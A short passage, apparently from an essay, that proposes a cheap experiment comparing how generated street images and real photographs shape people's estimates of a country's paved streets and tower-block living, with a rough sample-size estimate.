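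The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit people who have never visited a country and show each person 20 pictures from one of three sources, which would be a narrow set of generated streets, a varied set of generated streets, or photographs of randomly chosen addresses. A week later, they could ask what share of the country's streets are paved, or what share of its people live in tower blocks, and compare the answers with official figures. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 400 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference between two groups.
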